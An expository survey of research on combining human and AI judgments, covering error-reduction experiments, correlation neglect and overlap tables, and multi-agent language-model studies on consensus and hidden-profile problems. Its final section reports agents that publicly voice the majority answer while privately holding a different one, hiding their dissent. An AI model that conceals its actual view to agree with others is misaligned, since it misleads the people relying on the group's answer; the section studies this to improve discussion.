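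In the experiment, people's average error fell by 6.2 points with the first AI and 6.0 with the second. These reductions can exceed the measured values because people's first guesses did not make the best possible use of what they knew. The difference between the AIs was large only when the display highlighted the features that gave the AI an advantage over people, with reductions of 6.9 and 5.3 points. If the groups were similar in size, the results imply that people without the highlighting did slightly better with the second AI, with reductions of about 5.9 points for the first and 6.3 for the second. The measure correctly indicated which AI had more to offer, but people needed the highlighting to benefit from it.

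Two further analyses used existing data. In chest X-ray diagnosis, each of five image models provided information that radiologists' written reports lacked, and vice versa. In a test of spotting deepfake videos, an AI's predictions provided about 65% of the value of all the recorded information, and people's judgments provided about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions provided only about 30%, so these people did not use much of the AI's information.

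### From one inequality to every rectangle

If the payoff is minus the squared error, we can use the same calculation to check the plain substitutes inequality. In the umbrella record, the adviser's forecast reduces the mean squared error by 0.041 for someone who knows the decision-maker's choice and by 0.058 for someone with no other information, so the inequality holds.

The test's result depends on whether the record contains the advisers' estimates or their signals. When the outcome is the exclusive-or of two coins, the adviser's estimate is always 1/2, which helps no one predict the outcome, so the inequality appears to hold if the record contains only estimates. The failure shows up only if the record also includes how the coins landed. A decision-maker who records only the advisers' estimates can therefore miss the complementary information that makes their agreement misleading.

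The rectangle substitutes condition is much harder to check. Realistic signals produce an enormous number of rectangles, and many pairs of signals will never occur in the record, so their pooled estimates are unknown. Sampling error is also a problem when the condition only just holds. In the example of the two medical tests, the two sides of the inequality are equal, so the inequality would appear to fail in about half of all samples.

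The theorem about first estimates requires the condition to hold only after the adviser has named an interval containing its estimate, so a narrower check is enough. The decision-maker can group past cases into narrow bands by the adviser's estimate and test whether, within each band, the rest of the adviser's signal still helps predict the outcome. Guo and colleagues' method can measure this if we treat the decision-maker's signal and the band as existing information and the adviser's underlying facts as the new signal.

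This check catches the earlier example in which a shared coin hides an exclusive-or, because the adviser's private bit still helps the decision-maker within each band. But it still requires access to the adviser's facts, which for a language model include whatever it learned in training.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues measure overlap more directly. In their model, the decision-maker and the adviser each average cues from a common pool, and each cue is the true quantity plus an independent error. The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the adviser's cues that the decision-maker already has.

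They use it to study correlation neglect, the mistake of treating advice as independent of what one already knows. Write τ₀, τ_H and τ_A for the precision of the prior, the decision-maker's average and the adviser's average, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. If the decision-maker neglects the overlap, their mean squared distance from the true quantity is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

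The first term is the error the decision-maker expects, and the second is the penalty for overlap.

Suppose the quantity has a prior variance of 1 and each cue's error has a variance of 8. The decision-maker has eight cues, which gives a mean squared distance of 0.5 without advice. The adviser reports the average of four cues.

| Adviser's cues the decision-maker already has | λ | With the best use of both averages | If treated as independent |
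|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.437 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.489 | 0.520 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.560 |

With three shared cues, the advice contains one new cue and could reduce the error to 0.489, but double counting the shared cues raises it to 0.520. The decision-maker expects an error of 0.400 in every row, so they become more confident as their estimate gets worse. If they knew which three of their cues the adviser had used, they could subtract them, recover the new cue and reduce the error to 0.471. Asking an adviser what its answer is based on therefore helps.

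In this model, advice does harm when λ is above one half and τ_A is below (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). When λ is 0.75, advice does harm unless the adviser has at least eight cues, as many as the decision-maker has. Beyond that point, the adviser alone does better than a decision-maker who double-counts. So with this much overlap, advice can't make a decision-maker who double-counts do better than both parties would alone.

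A more capable model won't necessarily have a lower λ. If it draws more cues at random from the same pool, the share of its cues that the decision-maker already has stays about the same. New sensors or data sources could reduce that share.

Amin and colleagues leave measuring λ in practice to future work. Under their definition, λ is also the slope in a regression of the adviser's errors on the decision-maker's, using each party's average before it is combined with the prior. The decision-maker could estimate that slope from past cases with known outcomes.

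Signals can be either substitutes or complements when λ is low. In the table, when λ is zero, the adviser's average is worth less to the decision-maker (0.1) than to someone with no cues (0.33), so the signals are substitutes. The two fault alarms also make unrelated errors, but they are complements under squared error.

### Giving each agent one fact

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown signals by choosing the signals themselves. They split the facts of a case among several AI agents, let them talk, and compare the result with the answer that all the facts support.

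In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) asked four agents to fill the same three staff roles and gave each agent one private fact about the coming week. In a second task, six agents also had to notice that two facts described the same contract in different units and that another contract had been cancelled. Counting the duplicated contract twice is the same kind of mistake as correlation neglect.

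The agents exchanged proposals for ten rounds, sending numbers with explanations, numbers alone, or numbers with a fixed sentence that contained no facts. Six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families were used, with 240 runs for each task and type of message. Gao counted a group as agreeing if its members' final numbers were within one worker of each other for every role. The group was accurate if its median was within one worker of the full-information answer for every role.

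| Task | Messages | Runs ending in agreement | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining four facts | with explanations | 223 | 3 |
| Combining four facts | numbers alone | 21 | 13 |
| Combining four facts | with a fixed sentence | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate and cancellation | with explanations | 100 | 8 |
| Duplicate and cancellation | numbers alone | 38 | 37 |
| Duplicate and cancellation | with a fixed sentence | 2 | 2 |

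When the agents gave only numbers, 50 of their 59 agreements were wrong, compared with 11 of 323 when they also explained their numbers. The experiment reused eight fixed problems per task, so we can't infer from these counts how often agreement would be wrong on other problems.

Exchanging only numbers resembles the exchange of estimates in the agreement theorems. The numbers did contain usable information, because each agent could compare another's first proposal with the common starting point. Suppose the shared brief implies 20 workers, and each of four agents holds a different fact that adds two. All four start at 22 and agree at once. An agent that used the proposals to infer that the other three facts also add two each would move to 28, but an agent that only averaged the proposals would stay at 22. Signals that add up are the easiest case for the theory, so failures like this one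 come from how the agents update.

Explanations didn't always produce agreement. In the second task, 72 of the 240 groups with explanations had an accurate median even though their members still disagreed, so disagreement would have been a poor reason to reject the median. The median was accurate and the members agreed in 78 of 80 runs with Claude Sonnet or Claude Opus groups, but in only 14 of 160 runs with groups of the other four models.

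### Hidden profiles

A harder test uses facts that only make sense together. Psychologists call a problem a "hidden profile" if the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option and the private facts, once combined, reveal the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such problems.

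In one problem, four village leaders must choose between evacuating over a bridge, through a tunnel or up a hill. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, but each is nearly useless alone. The facts were chosen to be complements, so the agreement theorem gives no guarantee here.

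Across 15 models, only 30.1% of the agents' votes after discussion were right, compared with 80.7% when a single agent had all the facts. About 70% of the votes therefore went to options that the combined facts ruled out. This is a share of individual votes, not of groups that agreed. On three of the problems, 38.5% of votes by people in groups of four were right after discussion, compared with 23.3% of votes by GPT-4.1 agents.

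Longer conversations and larger groups didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds of discussion and worse with 20. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. *Silo-Bench* (2026) likewise found that agents with split data chose suitable ways to communicate but still failed to reach correct answers, especially in larger groups.

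What helped was getting the private facts into the conversation. Li and colleagues compared several methods on 18 problems:

| Exchange | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Share a few facts and a doubt, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Disclose everything in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the third method, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarise the evidence and vote. The gains may be unusually large on these problems, since Gemini 2.5 Flash got 55% of votes right after ordinary discussion on the full benchmark. But the models scored highly after full disclosure, which shows that they could combine the facts once they had them.

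Instructing one agent to argue against the others raised accuracy on three problems from 23% to 49% for GPT-4.1 but lowered it from 89% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used a controller to decide which agent should speak next and what to ask it. The controller could request unshared evidence, challenge the leading answer, ask a dissenter to explain, or call on an agent that had said little. Across 12 models, the average score on HiddenBench was 83% with the best controller and 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. Removing the option to call on quiet agents reduced accuracy the most.

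The comparison isn't exact, because Babu and colleagues took the 26% from earlier results on all 65 problems, while their own scores are all multiples of 1/45. That difference is unlikely to explain the 57-point gap.

### Agents that hide their disagreement

Agents may also agree in public while giving different answers in private. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. After each round of discussion, they asked every agent for an answer that the others wouldn't see.

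They model a group in which nearly everyone is wrong and a few agents are right. An agent in the minority states the majority's answer with probability c, and then also adopts it privately with probability a. If it states its own answer instead, the dissent leads to further revisions, and γ measures how strongly these favour the right answer. In each round, the share of agents that are right is multiplied by

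1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The correct minority grows only if c, the rate at which agents hide their dissent, is below γ/(γ + a). With a at 0.5 and γ at 0.6, this threshold is about 55%. Above it, the group settles on the wrong answer.

In the experiments, discussion helped less when c was further above the threshold, although the pattern was unclear on one of the four sets of problems. Telling agents that a correct dissent was worth more than agreement made them hide their views less often and increased the benefit of discussion.

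Models that reasoned before answering hid their views less often, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared evidence that supported their own choice. Discussion was more useful with reasoning switched off. Groups that started with a wrong majority recovered more often than the formula predicted. They recovered when private clues reached the whole group. The formula doesn't account for this because it includes only the agents' answers.
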